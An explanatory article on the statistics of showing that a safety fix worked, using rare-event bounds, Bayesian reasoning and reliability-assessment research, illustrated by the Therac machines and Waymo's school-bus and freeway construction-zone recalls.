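People who did not know how the machine was supposed to work might have found the typing error sooner. The older Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, the Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students began using it, because they made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Nobody received an overdose, because the machine had separate electrical circuits that kept the beam from turning on.

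Besides repairs to the known software errors, the FDA eventually required AECL to show that the changes had not affected other functions, and to repeat rigorous tests after every modification. Even then, one table of results that AECL submitted appeared to show that the typing fix did not work. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and promised to repeat the test.

The final changes included a circuit that could shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse without relying on the software, and a safeguard that kept the beam off when the turntable was in the wrong position. The FDA's Ed Miller wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software error, but was confident the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. That confidence had a better basis than AECL's claim about the switches, because the new circuit could protect a patient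 from an error nobody had found.

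## How much incident-free operation shows that a fix worked?

The amount of incident-free operation needed depends on how often the old software failed. If a robotaxi used to drive past one stopped school bus in every 20, the old software would have had less than a 1% chance of encountering 100 stopped buses without an incident, so a clean record over 100 buses is strong evidence of improvement. If it drove past only one in 10,000, the old software would nearly always have had a clean record over 100 buses too, and the developer would need about 30,000 encounters without an incident to show that the failure rate had fallen.

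### The rule of three

Suppose the changed software has the same unknown probability p of failing at every exposure, and that no exposure affects another. The chance of no incident in n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can find the value of p that would make a clean record unlikely, with a chance of just 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This approximation of the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

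After 1,000 incident-free encounters with stopped school buses, the upper limit on the incident rate is 3 in 1,000. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 incident-free encounters. A fleet that meets 200 stopped buses a day would need 150 school days, which is most of a school year. If one incident happens during that time, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of encounters, and the fleet needs about 47,000 encounters to reach 1 in 10,000.

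The 95% confidence level means that if the true incident rate were at or above the limit, a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time. To calculate the probability that the fix worked, engineers also need to estimate how likely it was to work before they saw the record.

### Comparing before and after

If there were several incidents before the fix, engineers can compare the two periods. Suppose a fleet had 12 incidents before the fix and three after it, with the same number of exposures in each period. If the fix changed nothing, each of the 15 incidents was equally likely to fall in either period, like a coin toss. There is one way to put none of them in the later period, and there are 15 ways to put one there, 105 to put two and 455 to put three. The chance of three or fewer is therefore

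(1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 576 / 32,768 ≈ 1.8%

If a robot has four incidents before a fix and one in the same amount of operation afterward, its incident rate has dropped fourfold. But if the fix had no effect, the chance that at most one of the five incidents would come after it is (1 + 5) / 2⁵, or about 19%. With so few incidents, a developer can't rule out luck as the explanation for the drop.

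When the exposures differ, the coin is biased. Let q be the later period's share of all the exposures, N the total number of incidents and a the number after the fix. The chance of a or fewer later incidents, if nothing has changed, is

sum over k from 0 to a of C(N, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k incidents out of N. The same counts can then be strong evidence or almost none:

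| Exposure after the fix, compared with before | 12 before, 3 after | 4 before, 1 after |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 46% | 63% |
| Half | 21% | 46% |
| Equal | 1.8% | 19% |
| Double | 0.03% | 4.5% |

If a developer reports 12 incidents in the year before a fix and three in the four months after it, that is very little evidence that the fix worked, because the old software would have produced about four in the same time.

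Even the 1.8% result leaves the size of the improvement uncertain. With 12 incidents before the fix and three after it, over equal exposure, the 95% range for the new rate runs from about 5% to 93% of the old one. The three later incidents had the same kind of outcome as the earlier ones, but if engineers trace all three to a different fault, the fix may still have removed the cause it targeted. They should decide what counts as the same cause before any later incidents occur, since it is tempting to find a new cause for each one.

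### The probability that the fix worked

Let π be the probability, judged before the robot goes back into service, that the fix works. Let m be the number of incidents the engineers would expect over the new period if it does not. If incidents occur independently, a useless fix has a chance of e^(−m) of producing a clean record anyway. A fix that works always produces one. By Bayes' theorem,

P(fixed | no incident) = π / (π + (1 − π)e^(−m))

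With π = 0.7 and m = 2, this is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.135), or about 0.95. Other values give:

| Incidents expected if the fix is useless (m) | π = 0.3 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The formula requires fewer exposures than the rule of three because it starts with an opinion about the fix, which should be based on evidence such as the tests before release. Yin and colleagues' finding that roughly 15% to 24% of fixes to operating systems were wrong would put π near 0.8 for an ordinary repair, though nobody knows whether robot fixes do as well. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point out that even thorough safety assessments may be wrong, citing the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima.

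The formula also assumes that the fix either works completely or does nothing. Suppose the 30% doubt consists of a 10% chance that the fix does nothing and a 20% chance that it halves the rate. With m = 2, a clean record then raises the probability of a complete fix to 0.89 instead of 0.95.

The formula also assumes that the fix adds no new fault. If the changed robotaxi waits correctly at buses but now brakes too late at roundabouts, it will still have no incidents at buses, and the formula will give a high probability that the fix worked even though the car has become more dangerous. Engineers have to count other kinds of incident separately.

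Engineers seldom know m precisely either. If the old software had one incident in 10,000 exposures, the 95% range for its true rate runs from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800. Over the next 20,000 exposures, m could be between 0.05 and 11. At the low end, a clean record raises the probability that the fix worked from 0.70 to only 0.71, and at the high end it raises it almost to 1. After a single incident, the engineers may have to reproduce the failure in simulation to estimate how often the old software would have failed.

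### What to require after a failure

If the repaired robot fails again, the developer will repair it again and may want to start a new count of incident-free operation. Littlewood and Wright (1997) explain why that can be too lenient in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. Their example was software for shutting down a nuclear reactor. The reactor's owner had volunteered to show statistically that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands (situations in which it had to act), by testing it on simulated demands representative of real ones.

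For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, and the software had to handle 4,602 demands without failing. If it failed during the test, the engineers would have to repair the fault. One proposal was that they then treat the software as new and repeat the same test. This is less strict than it sounds, because it ignores the failure as well as the demands the software passed before it. Littlewood and Wright note that software put through the same test repeatedly will eventually pass, even if nobody repairs it.

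A robot fleet can go months without an incident by luck. If incidents happen at random once a month on average, about 5% of the gaps between them last three months or more. The chance that at least one of 14 gaps lasts that long is roughly even. A company that announces a fix after every incident will sooner or later go three months without an incident after one of them, even if none of the fixes work.

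Littlewood and Wright instead keep the old record, failure included. They begin with a uniform prior, which treats every possible failure rate as equally likely, and calculate how many more clean demands the software needs. They did this for two kinds of requirement. One is a 99% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The other is a prediction, here an 82% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 demands. Both require 4,602 clean demands at the start, but they differ after a failure:

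| First failure on demand | Further clean demands for the rate requirement | Further clean demands for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,680 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,681 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,648 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 5,079 |

The second test is always harder under the prediction, but under the rate requirement it is easier if the software failed late in the first test. Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction for safety-critical systems because people want to know whether the system will fail while they rely on it. Having 99% confidence in a limit still leaves a 1% chance that the true rate is above it, possibly far above it.

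For a robot in continuous operation, their prediction has a simple form. If the robot has run for a time t with j failures, the chance that it will run for a further time s without one is

(t / (t + s))^(j + 1)

After one year without an incident, the chance of another such year is therefore only one half. To raise that chance to 95%, the robot needs 19 years without an incident, or about 38 years with only one. A fleet of 19 similar robots could accumulate 19 years of operation in one calendar year, but that record would support the 95% figure for one robot's next year, not for the whole fleet's.

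Littlewood and Wright pessimistically give no credit for the repair, even if it worked, because a single fault may account for very little of the system's unreliability. But their model also assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout, which is optimistic because the repair could add a worse fault. They say that this makes the model insufficiently conservative, and that such repairs would not be easy to model.

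### Deaths per mile

When an incident is very rare, it takes far more incident-free operation to show that a fix worked. In 2013, people driving in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars are at least as safe takes 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a report from RAND, a US research organisation. Showing that driverless cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers takes about five billion miles, because some deaths will occur during the test and the two rates are close together.

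Kalra and Paddock wrote that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years for such tests, and concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. Fleets have since grown. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's cars, at the two million miles a week they were driving in late 2025, would take less than three years, which is still too slow to judge a fix due for release next month.

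Showing that a fix worked usually takes much less driving than showing that fatal crashes are rare, because the original incident is more common than a fatal crash and engineers can count relevant encounters instead of miles. But 10,000 incident-free encounters with school buses don't show that a developer's cars rarely kill people.

### Cautious prior beliefs

The uniform prior treats a failure rate between 50% and 60% as being as likely as one between 0% and 10%, which nobody would believe of a robot already in service. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that when no event has occurred, different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. It recommends putting all the available information into the prior.

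Strigini, Zhao, Bishop and others doubt that engineers can justify a complete prior. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an engineer states only a few beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that a target has been met. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to driverless cars. Suppose an engineer has confidence θ that the cars meet a very demanding target and wants to claim that the failure rate is below a higher limit p. In the worst case, the rest of the probability lies just above p. Cars with much higher rates would probably have failed during the test, whereas cars just over the limit could easily have passed it. If the target is far below p, the engineer's confidence after n clean miles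 is roughly

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−np))

This is the earlier formula for a fix, with θ in place of π and np in place of m. Zhao and colleagues used a target of one hundredth of the human death rate. An engineer who was 90% confident that the cars met this target would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are as safe as human drivers. An engineer who was 10% confident would need 476 million miles, which is more than the rule of three requires.

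With this prior, no amount of incident-free driving can support a claim of better safety than the original target. When deaths occur, the conservative method can also require far more driving than the classical one. In an example with 43 deaths, it needed 79 billion miles, compared with about five billion for the classical method.

When a robot's failures do less harm, the required test distance is practical to cover. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 miles and an engineer is 90% confident that the robot meets a target ten times stricter, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough. A warehouse cart could cover that distance in a few months.

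### Unknown exposures and missing reports

All these calculations need a count of exposures, and developers often publish only miles. A fleet may drive as many miles in July as in May but meet hardly any school buses. If the developer installed its fix in June, three months without an incident would be almost no evidence that the fix worked. The developer may also have programmed its cars to avoid streets near schools. That would prevent incidents, but the record would be no evidence that the cars now behave correctly when they meet a bus.

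Encounters can be miscounted because the software has to recognise a bus before it can log one. If it mistakes a bus for a lorry and drives past, the log may show neither an exposure nor an incident. An independent count would help, for example from school bus timetables or human review of a random sample of video.

Exposures may also be less independent than they look. A fleet's 30,000 encounters might come from 150 bus stops, each visited 200 times. If the failure depends entirely on the layout of the street, the fleet has run only 150 independent tests, and the upper limit on the share of bus stops where the failure would occur is 3/150, or 2%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) is part of the research on what engineers can still claim when tests are not independent.

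Incidents can go unreported too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients took part and for how long. If people report a fraction r of incidents, the rule of three becomes 3/(rn). When they report one in four, 30,000 exposures with no reported incidents support the same limit as 7,500 with full reporting. In the example with π = 0.7 and m = 2, the engineers would then expect to hear of only 0.5 incidents if the fix were useless, so the probability that it works, given no reports, falls from 0.95 to 0.79.

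In a before-and-after comparison, a change in reporting has the same effect as a change in exposure. If the public is half as likely to report an incident after the news coverage fades, the "half" row of the table applies even though the cars met as many buses as before. Publicity can also make a good fix look useless, because people start to report incidents they would previously have ignored.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that reliability claims based on logs that lack detail can be dangerously optimistic, even when engineers try to use the data cautiously. They consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed four times, an engineer can't tell how many of those failures were missed dangers.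 Salako and Muhammad also note that when a car brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. To classify that decision, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked.

### Routes, seasons and bad luck

A robot may also face easier conditions after the fix than before it. If the incidents happened on dark winter mornings, the summer record may contain thousands of encounters but few in the dark. Engineers can compare periods with similar conditions, such as dark mornings before and after the fix, but each comparison then includes fewer incidents.

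Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much evidence an old record provides when conditions change. In their example, the same car moves from winter to summer driving, difficult scenes fall from 14% to 9% of the total, and an engineer is 90% confident that the car's failure rate is no higher in summer. A thousand failure-free winter scenes can then replace about 120 failure-free summer ones. Even this limited substitution depends on moving to easier conditions, so a summer record would be much weaker evidence for a claim about winter.

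Incidents also cluster by chance, and developers usually act after a bad period. Suppose a company operates in 100 cities, all with the same underlying rate of four incidents per quarter. In a typical quarter, about five cities will have eight or more incidents. If the company changes the software in those five, their average will probably fall to about four in the next quarter, even if the change does nothing.

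The incidents that led to the fix therefore exaggerate the normal rate. If they make m look like 2 when it is really 1, the engineers will report a probability of 0.95 instead of the correct 0.86. They could estimate the old rate from a longer period that includes quiet months, or leave out the cluster. A better method would be to install the fix in some randomly chosen cities first and compare them with the others over the same weeks. This also accounts for seasonal effects and most changes in reporting, but it leaves software known to be faulty on the road, which may be unacceptable if the incident could kill someone.

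### When the software changes again

Incident-free miles are evidence only about the version of the decision code in use at the time. A fleet that drives two million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks collects only 12 million miles per version. Even if all of them are incident-free, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one incident per four million miles at 95% confidence, however many years the fleet has been running.

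Developers can reasonably reply that most updates are small and that discarding the old record after each one would waste good evidence. A new map of a car park, for example, is unlikely to change how a car responds to a school bus. But how much of the old record counts as evidence for the new version depends heavily on how sure the engineers are that the update did no harm.

Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it was as safe as a human driver:

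| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles that the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessment of the old version could rely on 90% confidence that it met its target, while for the new version the engineer has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

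Small doubts about updates also add up. If engineers are 99% sure that each update is harmless and the doubts are independent, they can be only 82% sure that the last 20 were all harmless. A developer could defend each of those updates as minor and still have lost most of the support from its original record.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much a small doubt can matter when nothing limits how bad the new version might be. Suppose the old software is known to fail once in 1,000 demands and engineers are 99% sure that the replacement is no worse. In the worst case, if they are wrong, the replacement fails on every demand. The expected failure rate is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.999, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the old rate. Engineers who can rule out such a severe failure by testing will get a much lower figure.

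Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using beliefs about the old software as the prior for the new, even when the new software is certainly better. Suppose the old software was equally likely to fail on half of all demands or on one in 1,000, and the update reduces the failure rate in the bad case from one half to one in 100. After 100 clean demands, an engineer who used the old beliefs would rule out the bad case and expect one failure in 1,000. But the update has made the remaining fault harder to detect, because software that fails once in 100 demands has a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row. The correct expectation is about 3.6 failures in 1,000.

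Replay provides the best argument for applying the old version's record to updated software. Suppose the developer has kept the sensor data from all 30,000 clean encounters and runs the updated software on that data. If the software gives the same commands throughout, it would have had the same clean record. The limit of 1 in 10,000 then carries over, as long as the engineers did not use those recordings to develop the update. If the commands differ in 40 encounters, people can examine those 40.

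This works well for a small change to the rule set if the recordings include everything the software uses, such as the timing of sensor messages. A retrained network will probably give slightly different commands almost everywhere, and Yan and colleagues' results give reason to expect that some of them will be new errors. The developer then has to decide which differences matter and rely on simulated reactions for the rest, so only part of the record can count as evidence for the new version. If the sensors change, the old recordings may not be usable at all.

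A developer can also limit harm while the new version builds its own record. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes releasing a system in stages. The first few cars operate for a period short enough that the chance of an accident is acceptably low, even on cautious assumptions. If they have no accidents, that record can justify more cars or a longer period. For a school-bus fix, the developer might begin with 20 cars and expand only after a set number of encounters with school buses without an incident. Each new release would return to the stage that evidence from earlier versions can support.

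## Did the fixes hold in recent robotaxi recalls?

Waymo's robotaxis made the same kind of mistake again after the company had updated every affected car in two recent recalls, one involving stopped school buses and the other freeway construction zones. An earlier fix, for crashes into gates and chains, may have held, but there is little evidence. Waymo has published very little about how often its cars encounter a stopped bus, a closed lane or a gate, so outsiders can only estimate how much each fix helped.

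### An old rule and a new way of predicting

Waymo explained the school-bus fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software feature moved the robotaxi if it calculated that the car was blocking a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or school bus. Moving is sensible when a bus is trying to pull out, but a robotaxi facing a school bus with flashing red lights should stay where it is.

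According to Waymo, this feature existed before the problem began. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting robotaxi was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle. The robotaxi then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

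Interactions like this make a large rule set hard to review, and this one arose without anyone editing a rule. Engineers who reviewed the August release would have seen a change to prediction that may well have improved predictions on average. To foresee the failure, they would have needed to know that an older rule used those predictions and could override waiting for a bus. A regression test might have exposed the failure more easily, if the simulated bus had stayed still long enough for the software to start treating the robotaxi as an obstruction.

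Waymo changed the software's priorities instead of going back to the old prediction method. Getting out of another vehicle's way no longer outranks staying still for a school bus with active signals. This seems the better repair because it should still work after the next change to the predictions, but it helps only when the software detects that the signals are active.

### Eight weeks from first incident to fix

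| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August release across most of its fleet |
| 22 September | First incident that Waymo later links to the fault |
| 25 September to 14 November | Police issue 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo's field safety committee decides to release a fix early |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
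| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

In the first incident, the robotaxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a citation, and Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. In October, its engineers identified the cause while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the fault.

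The diagnosis is fairly convincing because it explains why the problem first appeared in September. The filing contains much less evidence about the fix. Waymo wrote that it installed the update after "successful validation" but didn't describe the tests. The same release included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, so even a sharp fall in incidents wouldn't show that the change in priorities was responsible.

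*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reported a more modest claim, that the updates had "meaningfully improved" performance, which would not rule out further illegal passes.

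### Austin's bus cameras

Austin's school district could check these claims because its buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. In November 2025 it listed 19 illegal passings by Waymo cars. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of them happened after Waymo had told the district about a software fix. The district's total had reached 20 by early January, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and 23 by the end of that month, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

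Whether those counts suggest an improvement depends on where one draws the line between before and after:

| Dividing line | Passings before | Passings after, to late January |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo tells the district about a fix | At most 14 | At least 9 |
| The district's list of 19 passings | 19 | 4 |

Allowing for holidays, Austin's buses probably ran for about 14 weeks before the district compiled its list and about seven more by late January. If the rate of passings had stayed the same, there would have been only about an 8% chance of four or fewer in the later period, so the second row is weak evidence of an improvement. The first row provides no such evidence. If Waymo told the district about the fix when it began installing it on 5 November, about nine of the 21 school weeks and at least nine of the 23 passings came afterwards.

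Some of the five passings after Waymo's message may have involved cars still running the old software, since the company did not finish updating the fleet until 17 November. The delay does not explain passings in January.

The counts also suggest that the fleet may have had more than one fault. Waymo linked 12 citations to the priority rule, but by the time of the recall Austin had documented 19 passings and Atlanta's schools another six. Police may not have cited every passing, which could explain the gap. But Atlanta's later total of nine goes back to May 2025, and any passing before the August release must have had another cause.

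### A wrong answer from Michigan

The best-documented case of a robotaxi passing a school bus after the fix happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The NTSB described it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Just before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central barrier. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus on its side of the road.

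The Waymo car's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance. While the car waited, another driver passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus altogether, five of them with human drivers, and none hit anyone.

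The priority rule from the recall may have played no part in this. The car had stopped and was waiting for an answer. Once the answer was "No", the software had no reason to apply a rule about active signals, so the November fix would not have prevented this passing even if it worked perfectly and a colleague had approved every line.

Waymo shares the blame with the assistant, because someone there decided that the car could act on one person's answer while its cameras faced a bus with flashing lights. The software's confidence was evidently low enough to trigger a request for help, and the NTSB's account doesn't explain why. A stricter design might require a second opinion before a car passes anything that could be a school bus. The car would wait longer, sometimes needlessly, but it would no longer depend on one person reading a video feed correctly.

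Two days later, Austin's schools reported that a robotaxi had again passed a school bus, this time one on a route for students with special needs. The NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January and named no probable cause for any of the Austin incidents in its preliminary account.

### Same outcome, or same cause?

| Incidents | Same outcome as before? | Same cause as before? |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 linked citations, up to 14 November 2025 | Yes | Yes, by Waymo's own analysis |
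| Austin's five or more passings after Waymo announced a fix | Yes | Unknown, and some cars may have lacked the update |
| 12 January 2026 | Yes | Probably not, since a wrong human answer came first |
| 14 January 2026 | Yes | Unknown |
| The later passings that NHTSA is examining | Yes | Unknown |

The 12 citations came before the whole fleet had the fix, so they show how often the original fault occurred, not whether the fix failed. The January passings repeated the outcome, but there is no public evidence that the original cause returned after 17 November, and Waymo could be right that it removed that cause.

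NHTSA opened its recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026 to settle both matters. It describes "a large number" of reported passings and says that most of those it identified in its first investigation came after the remedy date, but it has not published the counts. If its total includes the 12 linked citations, at least 13 passings must have come after the remedy.

The fix may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it, because that period was much longer. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update, while the following year had perhaps 36 weeks of school. If the same number of incidents happened in each period, the weekly rate fell by three quarters.

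Waymo's defence makes the November fix look even worse. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the company said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If citations are a fair guide to incidents, nearly all the passings after the fix happened between mid-November and the end of March, a period of about 15 school weeks. More passings in those 15 weeks than in the previous nine would mean that the weekly rate fell by at most 40%.

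This estimate is rough. If the fleet grew, it would have met more buses after the fix, and the rate per bus could have fallen further. Passings that nobody cited after March would also change the estimate. But Waymo cannot easily claim both that citations show how its cars behave and that the November update solved the problem.

### What a clean record since March is worth

School holidays account for about a third of the period Waymo cites, which ran for about 32 weeks from the start of April to the company's statement on 9 November. American schools typically close for ten or eleven weeks in summer, so the cars could regularly meet school buses in about 21 of those weeks.

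Waymo received the 12 linked citations in a little over seven weeks in the autumn of 2025. At that rate, it would have received about 35 in 21 school weeks. It received none, which holidays alone can't explain and which is strong evidence that something improved.

Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Blad. If that means at least 2,000 a week, the cars had at least 42,000 encounters in those 21 weeks. By the rule of three, no citations in 42,000 encounters would put the upper limit on the citation rate at about one per 14,000 encounters.

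However, citations are a poor measure of passings, because somebody has to see the car or check the bus's video, and then the police have to act. Waymo's first known incident produced no citation. If police cite one passing in ten, the limit becomes one passing in 1,400 encounters. Waymo could provide a much better figure from its own monitoring, which found that first incident without help from the police.

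The starting date also favors Waymo, because a count that starts just after the last failure begins with a clean record. The record since March is evidence about the software Waymo has run since then, including any changes it made after January. It provides very little evidence about whether the November update worked, which is the main question in NHTSA's query.

NHTSA would also need to know where and when the cars were driving to interpret the record fully. Austin's school district had repeatedly asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running, and if Waymo began avoiding some bus routes, that could explain part of the clean record.

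### Thirteen cars in freeway construction zones

Waymo started offering freeway rides in November 2025. Its staff knew that roadworks could be a problem. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported that a Waymo engineering director said construction and police activity can be different on freeways, and that collisions at higher speeds do more harm.

Waymo listed the first entries into construction zones in its next recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026):

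| Date | Place | Cars | How they got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2026 | Phoenix | 1 | Past ramp-closure signs |
| 19 April 2026 | Phoenix | 5 | Past ramp-closure signs |
| 18 May 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Between the cones closing a lane |

These 13 entries are a minimum, because Waymo also mentioned "other events" without listing them. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident, described signs, lights and police in the distance and said the car "sped up" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

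After the Phoenix entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation learned of and responded to closures. A month later, seven cars in another state drove between cones. If the April measures mainly concerned planned closures and ramp signs, they may have worked as intended and still left the cars able to enter closures another way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to issue a recall covering 3,871 vehicles.

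The company said its cars had entered construction zones because the software either put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the zone. The first is a fault in priorities, as in the school-bus case, and the second is a fault in perception. Fixing only the priorities would not stop a car from driving into a closed lane it had failed to recognise.

Waymo's remedy dealt with both. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. The company also changed its procedures for planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that had already entered. Slowing down is a weak backup for a perception failure, because it protects workers only if the software has recognised the zone by then.

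### Back on the freeway

News reports give different dates for when the cars returned to freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July for Phoenix. Waymo's 2 July filing with NHTSA should settle the question. In it, the company reported that it began updating the cars on 16 June, started to resume freeway operations on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. The July dates may refer to the return of public rides in particular cities.

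The next closed-lane incidents that Waymo reported came in October. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the company's later recall filing, lists eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. If there were none between the fix and October, the fix had appeared to hold for about 14 weeks.

Those 14 weeks would have been weak evidence, even though 13 cars had entered construction zones in the spring. The 13 entries happened on only three days, and cars that entered in the same area on the same day may well have met the same closure, so for estimating how often the software failed, the spring record is closer to three events than to 13. At a rate of three such days in the roughly 27 weeks between the start of freeway rides and the May restriction, the old software would have had about a one-in-five chance of going another 14 weeks without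 one.

In the autumn incidents, cars again drove into closed freeway lanes, but it is less clear whether the cause was the same. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the autumn recall also covers the sixth, so any sixth-generation cars in the 11 incidents would have been outside the earlier recall. Waymo had also expanded its California service in August, so its cars may have met more closures in the autumn than in the spring, and 11 incidents could be a lower rate than before.

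The sources give different dates for the November entry by three cars. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, cites a spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles who dated it to 5 November. On 17 November, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* placed it in the previous week, which began on 9 November. AutoSpies' summary of the filing lists three incidents on 9 November, so that date is more likely, although three cars on 5 November could also be among the eight earlier incidents. On either date, the entry came more than four months after Waymo finished installing the June remedy.

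In the other incident that month, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Kelety dates the incident to 6 November, which fits the period in the filing. The June remedy had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when the software detected a possible construction zone. The published accounts don't mention roadworks there, so that improvement may not have applied.

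### What California wants to see

On 11 November, the department barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited repeated entries into active construction zones. It pointed out that the latest entries had followed earlier restrictions and corrective action. Waymo also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets. The company said nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything in the recent construction-zone incidents on US 101.

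To get the order lifted, Waymo must show that it has taken "effective corrective actions". CBS News reports that the company must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The department will then review the changes and decide whether driverless freeway operations can resume.

This demand concerns outcomes, but the published conditions do not specify a number of test miles, a number of closures or a permitted failure rate, so two reviewers could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it was enough.

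While the order lasts, the absence of driverless cars from California's closed lanes will not be evidence about the software. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel, and these can produce useful evidence if someone counts the lane closures the cars encounter rather than the miles they drive, since most freeway miles contain no roadworks. If the cars encountered 300 different closures without trying to enter one, the upper limit on the rate of attempted entry would be about 1% of closures. Repeated passes by the same set of cones would be much less informative.

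A staff driver who takes control 100 metres before the cones keeps the car out of the closure, but the takeover doesn't show what the software would have done. Engineers would have to replay each takeover without the driver's action and count it as a failure if the car kept going. They could also rebuild the known entries in simulation and vary the spacing of the cones, the lighting and the surrounding traffic. Because many closures follow a published schedule, Waymo can send test cars to new ones every night instead of waiting to meet them by chance.

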